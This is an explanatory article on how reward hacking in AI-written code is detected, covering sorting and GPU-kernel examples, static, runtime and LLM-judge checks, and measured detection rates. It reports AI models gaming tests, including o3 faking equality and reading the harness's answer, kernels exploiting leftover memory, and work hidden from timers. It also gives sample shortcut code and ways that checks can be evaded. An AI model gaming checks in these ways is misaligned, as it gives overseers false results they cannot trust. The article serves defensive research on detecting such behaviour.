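# Detecting shortcuts in AI-generated code and auditing it for safety-critical use

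## What counts as a shortcut and how a check can find it

Shortcut detection in AI-generated code means checking whether a program passed its tests by doing the work its task required. The problem arose with coding agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them write files, run commands and read the results, so they can test and revise a program several times. Agents are usually judged by automatic tests, and during training the test result often serves as the reward. Some agents pass the tests without doing the required work, by writing a program that calls the software it should replace, stores the expected answers, or changes the test. Researchers call this reward hacking when it earns a score or a training reward. The term "shortcut" covers any way of passing a program's checks that breaks the task's rules or leaves the required work undone.

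Detecting shortcuts matters most in safety-critical software, whose failure can injure people or interrupt a service such as electricity or water. Approval of this software depends partly on test results, and a shortcut makes those results less reliable than they appear.

Many tests depend on a reference implementation, an existing program or routine whose output defines the correct answer. The test harness is the code that runs the submitted program, compares its output with the expected output and sometimes measures its speed. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, the harness allows six seconds per test case, and the agent can open and edit every file in its directory, including the tests. A banned routine is a function or library that the task or a coding standard forbids.

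### Three kinds of shortcut

Delegation means the program calls, wraps, links or copies the reference implementation or a banned routine. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Scaling Intelligence Lab's benchmark of AI-written GPU code, lists two versions. In one, the program calls a ready-made library routine in place of new GPU code. In the other, the program contains the new code but never calls it.

A program with stored or faked answers doesn't compute the result. It may hold the expected outputs, or return something that the comparison accepts regardless of its value. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a program by OpenAI's model o3 that returned an object which compares as equal to anything. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a milder form, in which code branches on the file names, sample inputs or strings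 in the visible tests. In formally verified code, the equivalent is an escape hatch, which makes the verifier accept a statement without proof.

Tampering changes the tests, expected outputs, harness or timer used to judge a program, rather than the program itself. Examples include weakening an assertion, marking a test to be skipped and replacing a scoring function.

A single program can combine several shortcuts. In another of METR's cases, o3 had to write a fast GPU routine. Its code searched the running harness for the correct answer, which the harness had already computed, and returned it. The code also switched off the synchronisation that the timing depended on, so the routine appeared to take almost no time. An audit that looked only for library calls would have missed both shortcuts.

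### Why an audit needs the rule in writing

Calling a tested library is good engineering in a product, because the library has had years of use and rewriting the routine brings new bugs. The same call is a violation if the task was to replace that library. The code is identical in both cases, so inspecting the code alone cannot distinguish them.

In existing checks, what counts as a shortcut depends on the task and its rules. *MoMHa* (2026), a system that screens AI-written code before running it, permits Python's `eval`, a function that executes text as code, in mathematical tasks and forbids it in most others. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), an agent may open the test files without penalty because the policy it received prohibits only changes to them. *AuraForge* (2026) also lets agents read the functional tests, but treats any viewing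 of the reference implementation as a violation, however the agent reached it.

A useful rule against shortcuts names the specific acts it forbids. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from its executable. Under those instructions, finding the source code, wrapping the executable or installing the original tool does not count as a solution. A rule about intent is much harder to apply. METR left one task out of its counts because models kept using PyTorch operations that the task forbade, and METR could not tell whether the models had learned to do this as a strategy or had forgotten the instructions. An auditor who checks only whether the program used a forbidden operation does not have to answer that question.

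Agents do not reliably follow written rules, so their compliance still has to be checked. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) found that telling agents not to replace missing dependencies made them do it less often but did not stop it. Some agents broke rules they had just quoted, though the samples were small. In 2025, METR found that instructions not to cheat had almost no effect on o3 in one task.

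The rule should also specify whether a failed attempt counts as a shortcut. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each coding run two labels, one for whether it contained a shortcut and one for whether the shortcut made the visible tests pass. An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another has attempted a shortcut and gained nothing by it. Someone deciding whether to trust that agent would want to know about the attempt, though it may not matter to someone checking a benchmark score.

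### A sorting function with a fallback

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers in Python without the built-in sort, and the agent submits this:

```python
def my_sort(items):
    try:
        return quicksort(items)
    except RecursionError:
        return sorted(items)

def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) < 2:
        return items
    pivot = items[0]
    low = [x for x in items[1:] if x < pivot]
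    high = [x for x in items[1:] if x >= pivot]
    return quicksort(low) + [pivot] + quicksort(high)
```

The function `quicksort` takes the first number, splits the rest into those smaller than it and those not smaller, and calls itself on each part. On a shuffled list of 10,000 different numbers, these calls nest a few dozen deep. On a list already in order, the first number is always the smallest one left, so one part is empty each time and the calls nest once for every number. By default, Python raises an error at about 1,000 nested calls. The last line of `my_sort` then passes the whole list to `sorted`, the banned routine.

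Ordinary tests would include an empty list, a short sorted list, some duplicates and perhaps a long shuffled list. None of these comes near 1,000 nested calls. Reaching that depth takes a long list that is already sorted or has many equal values, and a tester has no particular reason to try either. Lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology make the general point that many defects lie on execution paths that tests rarely exercise. *AIRA* (2026), a proposed method for inspecting AI-written code, argues that such code tends to catch errors and keep running without reporting them. If so, exception handlers are a sensible place to start looking for shortcuts.

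The fallback can cause a failure even though it sorts correctly. If the rule exists because the program will run on a device without the built-in sort, the function will work there until it receives a long sorted list, then crash.

### Checks that read the program

A static check inspects the source code or the compiled file without running it. The simplest is a text search. Searching for `sorted(` finds the fallback, but it also flags a harmless function named `is_sorted(` and a comment such as `# does not use sorted()`. It misses `getattr(builtins, "sor" + "ted")`, which assembles the name while the program runs. Text search takes little compute, so it often comes first. For example, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) applies text patterns to each ProgramBench run before a language model judges it.

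A syntax tree is the parsed program, a nested structure of statements, calls and names. It leaves out comments and keeps `is_sorted` distinct from `sorted`. A check on the tree can also reject constructs that could disguise a shortcut. *SeqMaestro* (2026) rejects AI-written code that mentions `getattr`, `eval` or `exec`, or that imports anything outside a short list. It acknowledges that only isolating the process stops a sufficiently patient adversary. Tree checks still raise false alarms. One of the 29 in *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) produced repeated warnings because it did not recognise names defined in nested helper functions.

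A call graph records which functions can call which others, and it helps in larger programs. If the same project uses `sorted` to order a menu, both a text search and a tree check will flag the menu code, while a call graph can show that `my_sort` never leads there. A path from `my_sort` to `sorted` is good evidence of a possible violation, but a missing path is much weaker evidence that there is none, at least in Python. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) checked the call graph of asciinema, a program for recording terminal sessions, by running the program. The graph classed 123 of the 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those 123 ran. Adding four missing calls to the graph made 50 of the 113 reachable.

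They also cite an earlier comparison on 39 Python projects, in which the graphs of a widely studied tool, PyCG, contained only 49% of the calls that occurred. The main cause was calls on built-in types, and a fallback written as `items.sort()` would be such a call. PyCG does better on small test programs. In *CPyGraph* (2026), PyCG and a newer tool each produced a graph with no missing calls for 103 of 112 such programs.

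Compiled files need other methods. In a C version of the example, the fallback would call `qsort` from the C standard library. If the program loads that library when it starts, the compiled file must list `qsort` among its symbols, the names of the outside functions it needs. The list of linked libraries is less useful here because almost every C program links the standard library. If the builder copies the library code into the file and strips the names, neither list shows `qsort`, and an auditor has to recognise the library code by its structure.

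*DERED* (2026) does this partly by following call paths from a file's entry points to a suspect area of code. It calculates a weight for each path by dividing by the number of functions called at every step. An entry function that calls `quicksort` and `qsort` would give each a weight of one half, even though the fallback almost never runs, because the weights reflect only how the code connects.

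### Checks that run the program

A dynamic check observes what a program does while it runs. One method, tracing, records which lines or calls execute. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used a coverage tool to trace lines and a profiling hook to trace calls. Another method removes the reference and runs the program without it. *ProgramBench* (2026) deletes every file whose hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, matches that of the original executable. This stops a submission from wrapping an exact copy, but it misses a copy with even one changed byte, because the hash is different.

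In the sorting example, a tester can replace `sorted` with a routine that raises an error. The result depends entirely on the input.

| Check | Shuffled list, 10,000 different numbers | Sorted list, 2,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Compare output with the reference | Pass | Pass |
| Trace the calls | No call to `sorted` | Call to `sorted` |
| Run with `sorted` disabled | Pass | Crash |

Disabling `sorted` does not cover everything. Ordinary Python code cannot replace the `sort` method of lists, so a fallback through `items.sort()` would survive.

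Held-out tests, which the program's author never saw, work well against stored answers, because a function that had memorised the visible lists would fail on a new one. They do not help against delegation, which gives the right answer on new inputs too. Other shortcuts can also pass them. Jiang and colleagues ran 12 hidden cases per problem and still found 150 runs in which a program with a shortcut passed them all.

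Combining methods recovers some of this. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures which branches of a submitted change the official tests never execute, and calls them "ghost branches". The fallback in `my_sort` is a ghost branch. A language model then writes a new test for the suspect behaviour, and the test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the submission fails. Across five benchmarks, this method refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions (34.4%), a figure that includes overlooked requirements as well as shortcuts. No test of output could refute `my_sort`, because its output is correct, but the coverage record would still lead an auditor to the right line.

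In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) confirm a shortcut only if the source contains a suspect pattern, the program passes the ordinary harness and it fails a stricter one. They require all three because a suspect pattern may never run, or may have nothing to do with why the program passed. This method suits faked answers and tampering, but it would not flag `my_sort`, which passes both harnesses.

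### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that checks for shortcuts in a program or in its trajectory, which is the record of the agent's messages, commands and edits while writing the program. A judge can use evidence that no pattern describes, such as a remark by the agent that it will use the built-in sort if recursion fails. Given the rule and the short listing above, a capable model should detect the fallback.

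Long trajectories are harder to judge. In *RH-Detect* (2026), two inexpensive models exceeded 93% accuracy overall, but the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long trajectories. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, found that judges made errors partly because they tended to accept a shortcut if the user in the trajectory had accepted it. The best model's score, which combines misses and false alarms, rose from 45% on single trajectories to 63% when it could compare several. That study tested models from January 2026 on synthetic trajectories.

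### What no check can settle

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem concerns the relation between a program's input and output, as lecture slides from Brown University explain. Whether a program ever calls `sorted` is a question about its inner workings, but a similar argument applies. If we add a call to `sorted` after the last line of a program that doesn't otherwise use it, the call happens only if the original program finishes. A tool that could always predict the call could therefore always predict whether a program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

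Static tools can still answer the question for many programs, including `my_sort`. But any such tool must, for some programs, flag a call that never happens, miss one that does, or give no answer. This limit applies to rules about behaviour, such as "The program must never sort by any built-in means". A tool can always check the rule "The source must not contain the name `sorted`", because it concerns only the program's text.

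Dynamic checks are limited in a different way, because they cover only the runs they observe. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra allowed an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, where a tester can try them all. This is rarely practical, because a function that takes a list of just ten 32-bit integers has about 2 × 10^96 possible inputs.

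### Recall and false-alarm rate

Every check makes mistakes, so an auditor needs to know how many and what kind. Recall is the share of shortcuts that a check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of shortcut-free programs that it flags.

Real shortcuts can be rare. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), two LLM judges examined 453 GPU programs that had passed stricter tests, and the audit confirmed six shortcuts. Suppose those six were all there were, and an imaginary check produced these results:

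| | Contains a shortcut | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 5 (caught) | 22 (false alarms) |
| **Not flagged** | 1 (missed) | 425 (correctly passed) |

Recall is 5 out of 6, or 83%, and the false-alarm rate is 22 out of 447, or about 5%. Even at these rates, 22 of the 27 flagged programs are honest. Claude Opus 4.5 had the opposite problem in tests by Deshpande and colleagues, where it raised no false alarms but missed a large share of the shortcuts.

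One practical approach is to run two checks in sequence. *AuraForge* first runs a broad scan that favours recall and flags, for example, every download from a code-hosting site. A language model then reads each flagged trajectory and decides whether the agent obtained the reference. This second check removes false alarms but cannot recover shortcuts the scan missed.

Recall is also the harder of the two to measure, because it requires knowing how many shortcuts went undetected. METR compared a search for suspiciously high scores with a language-model monitor on the same set of runs. Together they found five real cases. The score search found three and the monitor found four, which would put their recall at 60% and 80%. Both percentages are upper limits, because the count leaves out any shortcuts that both methods missed.

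## Searching GPU kernel source for calls to the reference

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processor, where thousands of threads execute it at once on different parts of the data. Neural networks do most of their computing in kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication. Most programmers don't write these kernels themselves. They call an operation in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, which launches a kernel that specialists have already tuned, often from a closed-source library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS.

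Tuning a kernel can take years. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, and adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs took until two years after their release. KernelBench tests whether language models can do this work. It is also a natural place to look for delegation, because a model can reach the tuned kernel it has to replace with a single function call.

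### How KernelBench sets the task

Each of the 250 tasks supplies a reference implementation, a Python class called `Model` whose `forward` function does a computation in PyTorch. The language model must write a class called `ModelNew` that gives the same output with custom code, for example in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for kernels. The computation is a single operation in 100 tasks, a short sequence of operations that one kernel could combine in another 100, and a whole network in the other 50.

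The harness runs both classes on five random inputs, compares their outputs and times each class. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the new program's time. The benchmark's measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks in which the program is correct and its speedup is greater than p. So fast_0 counts every correct program, and fast_1 counts only those faster than PyTorch.

Suppose the task is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. This program passes the correctness test:

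```python
class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(x)
```

Testing it on five million inputs instead of five would change nothing, because both classes run the same tuned kernel.

Whether this breaks a rule depends on which description of the task applies. Ouyang and colleagues let the model choose which operations to rewrite and which programming libraries to use, which would allow a program to rewrite one operation in five and leave the rest to PyTorch. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* page describes the task more narrowly, as replacing PyTorch layers with custom implementations.

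The Scaling Intelligence Lab lists two delegation patterns: a library call in place of new code, and a custom kernel that the program never calls. The second is easier to overlook because a reader who sees a long kernel in the file may assume that the program uses it. The lab also lists tricks with memory reuse and timing, which an auditor can detect more reliably by running the program.

The lab advises inspecting any output with a high score. This helps less against plain delegation, which runs at about the speed of the original and so rarely stands out. An exception is a call to `torch.compile`, PyTorch's own optimising compiler. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PassNet* that a program can pass a KernelBench-style test by handing the work to this compiler, for which they cite speedups of up to 2.27 times. A program could therefore beat plain PyTorch without containing any new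 kernel.

### Why delegation earns a reward

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on KernelBench tasks to train a language model to write CUDA kernels. Incorrect programs scored zero, and correct ones scored 0.3 plus their speedup over PyTorch. A program that copied the PyTorch operation therefore scored about 1.3, while a correct kernel that the model wrote itself scored only 0.8 if it ran at half PyTorch's speed.

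The training method can enlarge this advantage. In the simpler of the two set-ups, the model wrote 16 programs for each task. The method subtracted the group's mean score from each program's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 15 programs fail and the sixteenth copies PyTorch, the mean is about 0.08 and the standard deviation about 0.31. The copy gets a training signal of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so a model that rarely writes a working kernel would learn mostly from its shortcuts.

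Baronio and colleagues saw frequent reward hacking in early experiments with a small 7-billion-parameter model, which was partly why they moved to a stronger one, QwQ-32B. The larger model still relied on PyTorch for some work, but more selectively. When a task had a sequence of operations, it combined the simple ones in a new kernel and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch.

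In a hypothetical program, a convolution takes 9 milliseconds and three simple operations take 1 millisecond each, so PyTorch needs 12 milliseconds. If a model leaves the convolution to PyTorch and writes one kernel that does the three simple operations together in 1 millisecond, the total falls to 10 milliseconds. The program is then 1.2 times as fast, although the model did not change the slowest operation.

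### Kevin's text rules

Baronio and colleagues describe three forms of delegation. Some programs copied the PyTorch code. Others put a faulty CUDA kernel inside a `try` statement and called PyTorch when the kernel failed, much like the fallback in `my_sort`. A third group made the new class a subclass of the reference class, so it inherited the working `forward` function. For each form, the researchers added a rule that gave zero reward to any program containing certain text.

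| Text that earns zero | Shortcut it targets | Honest code it would reject | Delegation it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional` | Copying the PyTorch operation | A class based on `torch.nn.Module`, as KernelBench requires | `torch.relu(x)`, or `nn.ReLU()` after `from torch import nn` |
| `try` or `except` | Falling back to PyTorch after an error | Code that catches a compiler error to print a clearer message | An `if` statement that selects PyTorch |
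| `pass` | Inheriting from the reference class | A comment such as "second pass computes the variance" | A subclass with a line of documentation in place of `pass` |

The last two columns are based on the wording of the rules, not on measurements. If the check matches substrings rather than whole words, it would also reject a variable called `entry`, which contains `try`.

The first rule cannot have worked exactly as described. Baronio and colleagues present one kernel as a success even though its class derives from `torch.nn.Module`, stores its weights in `torch.nn.Parameter` and initialises them with `torch.nn.init`. Taken literally, the rule would have given this program a score of zero. Their prompt permits parameters, containers and initialisation from `torch.nn`, so the check presumably allowed them too. An auditor who copies the published rule without these exceptions would reject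 almost every legitimate program.

The rule also misses some PyTorch calls in the same task. The reference implementation runs a three-dimensional convolution and then calls `torch.tanh` and `torch.clamp`, whose names do not contain `torch.nn`. The convolution is also available as `torch.conv3d`, so a program could store its own weights, call that function and pass the search while still using PyTorch for the most compute-intensive operation. Elsewhere, Baronio and colleagues describe the rule as covering any PyTorch functional operator, and a check written that way might catch `torch.conv3d`.

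A longer list of forbidden strings would help, but PyTorch has many ways to run the same operation. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu et al., 2026) treats calls to `torch.matmul` and to ATen, the C++ library beneath PyTorch, as reward hacking. A KernelBench program can avoid the forbidden strings by calling ATen directly from C++ code, which it can include with its CUDA code as a string inside the Python file. If the reference class is in scope, as the inheritance shortcut requires, `ModelNew` can also avoid them by creating a copy of `Model` and calling it.

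False alarms do less harm in training than in an audit. In training, the model gets no reward for an honest program that is rejected, and it can learn to write comments without the word "pass". But it can also learn to call the reference under a name that the rules do not cover. In an audit, an engineer must spend time on each false alarm, and the author may be unable to change the code to suit the checker.

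### Following names to the kernel

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, check that the program contains a custom kernel it can reach, whereas a text rule looks for code that should be absent. They trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code, and found six types of shortcut.

Their static reachability analysis has three steps:

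1. It parses the program into a syntax tree and lists the kernels. A Triton kernel carries the marker `@triton.jit`, and a CUDA kernel is a function that the program registers through PyTorch's `load_inline`.
2. It starts from the main class and collects every name mentioned there. If a name belongs to a function or class at the top level of the file, it collects the names in that code too, and continues until it finds no new ones.
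3. It looks for the kernels among the collected names. If none of them is there, the program gets zero reward.

The following program expands one of their examples. The task is to replace PyTorch's GRU, a type of recurrent network layer.

```python
@triton.jit
def copy_kernel(src, dst, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    tl.store(dst + i, tl.load(src + i, mask=i < n), mask=i < n)

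def triton_copy(x):
    out = torch.empty_like(x)
    n = x.numel()
    copy_kernel[(triton.cdiv(n, 256),)](x, out, n, BLOCK=256)
    return out

class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, size):
        super().__init__()
        self.gru = torch.nn.GRU(size, size)

    def forward(self, x, h0):
        output, _ = self.gru(x, h0)
        return triton_copy(output)
```

PyTorch computes the entire GRU, and the custom kernel copies the result to another area of memory. Tehrani and colleagues call this an identity kernel. The analysis finds `triton_copy` in the main class and follows it to `copy_kernel`, so the program passes. If the last line were `return output`, the analysis would not reach `copy_kernel`, and the program would get zero.

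The same reasoning gives a result for each of the six types:

| Type | What the program does | Does it pass the reachability test? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation and has no custom kernel | No |
| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch, then copies the result with a custom kernel | Yes |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | Yes |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and discards its result | Yes |
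| Ghost optimization | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs | Yes |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel and never mentions it again | No, unless it reaches another kernel |

The check can miss a forgotten kernel because it requires only one reachable kernel. A program could define a full attention kernel, never call it, and still pass because it uses a small kernel to add two arrays.

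Ghost optimization passes because the analysis collects names from every branch, including those that never run. In Tehrani and colleagues' example, the program uses PyTorch if a certain variable is empty, which it always is. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a version that is harder to judge from the source, in which the program skips the custom kernel in one of two modes. It checks `self.training`, a PyTorch flag that indicates whether a network is being trained or used. The branch with the kernel could run, so an auditor would also need to know which mode the harness uses.

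The analysis can also miss kernels that an honest program uses. If the program keeps its kernels in a top-level dictionary and looks them up by name, the main class mentions the dictionary, but the second step follows only functions and classes, so the analysis would not find the kernels inside it. CUDA code raises a different problem because the function registered through `load_inline` is usually ordinary C++ that launches the kernel. That function could call ATen instead, and an analysis of the Python syntax tree would still count it as a kernel.

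### What a judge or a second rule can add

Programs that pass the reachability test go to an LLM judge, which is also GPT-5. Its prompt describes the known types of shortcut and includes a label for unknown ones. The judge can recognise that copying an array does not implement a GRU, or that adding zeros has no effect. The reachability analysis cannot do this, so the judge is the only defence against four of the six types. Because GPT-5 both writes and judges the programs, it may fail to recognise some shortcuts in either role. The later discussion of altered tests covers the accuracy of LLM judges.

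On 264 problems, the share of programs that were correct on the first attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0% after training. Tehrani and colleagues do not report how many programs each check rejected or how many shortcuts got through, so we cannot use the higher score to judge how well the checks worked.

A judge's instructions also affect what it finds. *KernelBench-Verified* told the two judges to decide whether a program computed the same mathematical function as the reference, and gave them the program's measured speed and memory use. A program that calls PyTorch computes the same function, so the audit's six confirmed shortcuts are weak evidence about how common delegation was.

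A static checker could catch some identity kernels without a judge. *CodeChecker*, which checks generated kernels, requires the program to define and launch a kernel and forbids PyTorch computing functions inside `forward`. A program that calls `torch.relu` and then copies the result with a kernel would meet the first condition but fail the second. The GRU example is harder to catch because `forward` contains only `self.gru(x, h0)`. To recognise this as a PyTorch call, a checker must connect it to the line in `__init__` that creates the layer.

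The second condition matters because one trivial kernel is enough to satisfy the first. A detector in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) has the same weakness. It flags a program only if the program relies entirely on PyTorch's library operators, so adding an identity kernel would evade it. The paper also reports that once an agent used a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it, so one missed shortcut can affect a whole series of programs.

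### Measured rates

Kevin and the GPT-5 work don't report how accurate their source checks are, but related projects give some figures. The most detailed come from Liu and colleagues, whose models wrote compiler passes, which are rules that find a pattern of operations in a network and replace it with faster code. During development, 29% to 50% of submissions from leading models contained an exploit, most commonly a call to a PyTorch function such as `torch.matmul` in place of new code.

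A check on the abstract syntax tree (AST) intercepted 78% of the violations. It missed code such as `in_0 + in_1`, which contains no function name. If the two values are PyTorch arrays, Python passes the addition to PyTorch, which runs its own kernel. Liu and colleagues added a check that intercepts operations while the program runs, and they credit it alone with 18% of "violations missed by AST inspection". It is unclear whether this means 18% of all violations or 18% of those the first check missed. Either way, 78% is an upper limit on recall, for the same reason that METR's figures are.

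False alarms can outnumber real violations. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) used a static scanner on AI-written accelerator kernels and settled doubtful cases by reading the source. The scanner flagged twelve programs as cheating that had passed all the tests, but the review cleared them and confirmed only one violation. The scanner looked for a fixed arrangement of Python wrapper, registration and launch, and did not fully cover honest programs arranged differently. It also had trouble with ATen calls that only allocated memory or read an array's shape. The GRU example contains such a call, `torch.empty_like`, which reserves space for the output and computes nothing. Almost any custom kernel needs something similar, so banning all PyTorch calls would not work.

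*KernelGenBench* (2026) starts with a syntax-tree scan that blocks calls such as `torch.ops.aten` and some ways of disguising them, then observes the program as it runs. Together, its checks stopped 13 shortcut submissions when models had one attempt at each task and 30 when they had five.

The largest count comes from public programming competitions. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues combined static rules with checks for physically impossible speeds and an LLM judge. The judge's most confident findings became new static rules, which take less compute to run and are easier to inspect. After they introduced the system, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998). Part of the fall may have other causes, because the comparison is between two periods in live competitions. The comparison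 also does not isolate the effect of the static rules.

### What a clean source check establishes

A source check may find no banned names in `ModelNew` and a path to a custom kernel. The absence of those names is certain, but it rules out delegation only if the list covers every route to the operation, including aliases, operators such as `+`, and calls from C++ code. The path shows that the program refers to the kernel somewhere the analysis can follow, but the kernel may never run, or the output may not depend on it.

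A failed reachability test can be stronger evidence. If the program has no dynamic lookup or other construct that the analysis cannot follow, an unreachable kernel never runs, so the correct output must have come from somewhere else. If the kernel is reachable, an auditor has to read its code or observe the program as it runs to determine whether the kernel produced the output.

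## Observing what a GPU kernel runs

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write CUDA kernels and then try to make them faster. The company claimed speeds 10 to 100 times those of PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange presented the resulting archive as a verified dataset. People outside the company then tested the kernels. In a later statement, reposted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited a user called @main_horse with discovering that the system had found a way to cheat.

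According to the statement, the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and it could also exploit other flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened its harness and promised to revise the paper and its results. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, still found some of the results impressive, but called some of the kernels bogus. Sakana's revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduces a benchmark, robust-kbench, and criticises earlier ones for their loopholes and for testing under too few conditions.

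A search for banned names might have missed kernels that use a memory exploit, because the exploit depends on how the program and the harness share the GPU's memory. An auditor has to observe the program as it runs.

### How a program that computes nothing can pass

Suppose the task is again ReLU, and the submitted program is this:

```python
class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
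        return torch.empty_like(x)
```

The call to `torch.empty_like` writes nothing to the memory it reserves, so the program returns whatever that memory already contained. This can be the correct answer if the harness works in the following order:

1. The harness runs the reference implementation on a random input. PyTorch reserves a block of GPU memory for the output, and the GPU writes the correct answer there.
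2. The harness copies the answer to the computer's main memory for later comparison and discards the GPU copy. PyTorch keeps the block for reuse without erasing it.
3. The harness runs the new program on the same input. The program needs a block of the same size, and PyTorch assigns it the one that has just become free.
4. The program returns the block unchanged. The output matches the reference, and the measured time is close to zero.

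Running the new program before the reference would expose it, as would filling the free memory with an obviously wrong value just before the new program runs. Testing more random inputs would not, because the reference writes a fresh answer into the block each time.

This can also happen by accident if a bug stops a kernel from writing part of its output and leftover values from the reference fill the gap. The remedy is the same either way, so the auditor does not need to know whether the reuse was deliberate.

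### Recording which kernels launch

*Dr. Kernel* trained language models to write Triton kernels in a test environment called KernelGym, which records the kernels each program launches. An earlier project, AutoTriton, had given zero reward to any program without the marker `@triton.jit`. *Dr. Kernel* tested AutoTriton's released model on KernelBench's single-operation tasks and found that about 10% of its programs still contained hacks, such as a kernel the program never called.

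KernelGym adds a recorder to the part of Triton that launches kernels. It runs each program in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes and measures the running time in both. If no Triton kernel executes in either mode, KernelGym marks the program as incorrect, even if its output is right. It checks both modes because some programs read the `self.training` flag. One of these contained a kernel for LayerNorm, a common network operation, but never called it. In training mode, which is PyTorch's default, the program also skipped the real computation and so appeared very fast.

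This check detects three of the six shortcut types that Tehrani and colleagues described: programs with no custom kernel, programs that define one but never call it, and programs that call it only in a branch that never runs. Their reachability analysis could not detect the last of these.

The GRU program from the previous section would still pass, because the recorder registers the launch of `copy_kernel`. A kernel that adds zeros would also pass, as would one whose output the program discards. If KernelGym requires a launch in only one mode, a program could run its kernel in that mode and skip it in the other. Comparing the two running times might reveal this. An auditor should also check how the recorder treats `torch.compile`, because PyTorch's compiler generates its own Triton kernels.

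### Measuring how much work the kernel does

*Dr. Kernel* deals with trivial kernels separately, by measuring their share of the running time:

profiling ratio = GPU time spent in the generated kernels ÷ total GPU time

In one program, the model had replaced only a simple summation, and its kernel took 0.014% of the GPU time. In a better program, the generated kernels took 86.15%. Both programs pass the launch check.

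The researchers added the ratio to the training reward and used it to decide which programs to train on. They discarded programs with a ratio below 0.3, kept those above 0.4, and kept those in between with a probability that rose from zero to one. They would have discarded the earlier hypothetical program, which left a 9-millisecond convolution to PyTorch and did the rest in 1 millisecond, because its ratio is 0.1.

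A high ratio does not rule out delegation, since the program that reached 86.15% still left a convolution to PyTorch. The ratio also measures only time, so a slow kernel that does nothing useful would raise it. The reward for speed discourages such kernels in training, but an auditor who looks only at the ratio could miss one.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the launch check, then applied the check to both versions when measuring the results. The version trained without it stopped improving after about 50 training steps. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the check, the share of hacked programs fell from about 20% to about 3% on tasks that combine several operations, and the final share on single-operation tasks was 1.7%.

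If the researchers used the same launch check to count hacks, these figures leave out trivial kernels, which the models did start to write. The share of programs at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. With the profiling ratio and a correction that stabilised training, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote programs at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch on 20.0% of its attempts at multi-operation tasks, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning.

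### Work that the timer misses

A record of launches also doesn't show whether the measured time covers all the work. A program usually sends work to a GPU through a queue called a stream, then continues without waiting for the result. KernelBench's harness placed start and end markers in the main stream and measured the time between them. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on KernelBench with running speed as the reward, and the model learned to put work in other streams.

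Suppose a matrix multiplication takes 5 milliseconds. The program starts it in a second stream, and the main stream reaches the end marker after 0.1 milliseconds. The harness therefore records 0.1 milliseconds. If PyTorch also takes 5 milliseconds, the program appears to be 50 times faster. The multiplication finishes before the harness compares the outputs, so the answer is correct.

In early training, 82 of 250 programs (32.8%) used this shortcut, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Li and colleagues found that changing the model's instructions was not enough, so they changed the harness to make the main stream wait for all the others before it records the end time. After further training with this and other corrections, the average speedup was 3.12-fold and the median was 1.42-fold.

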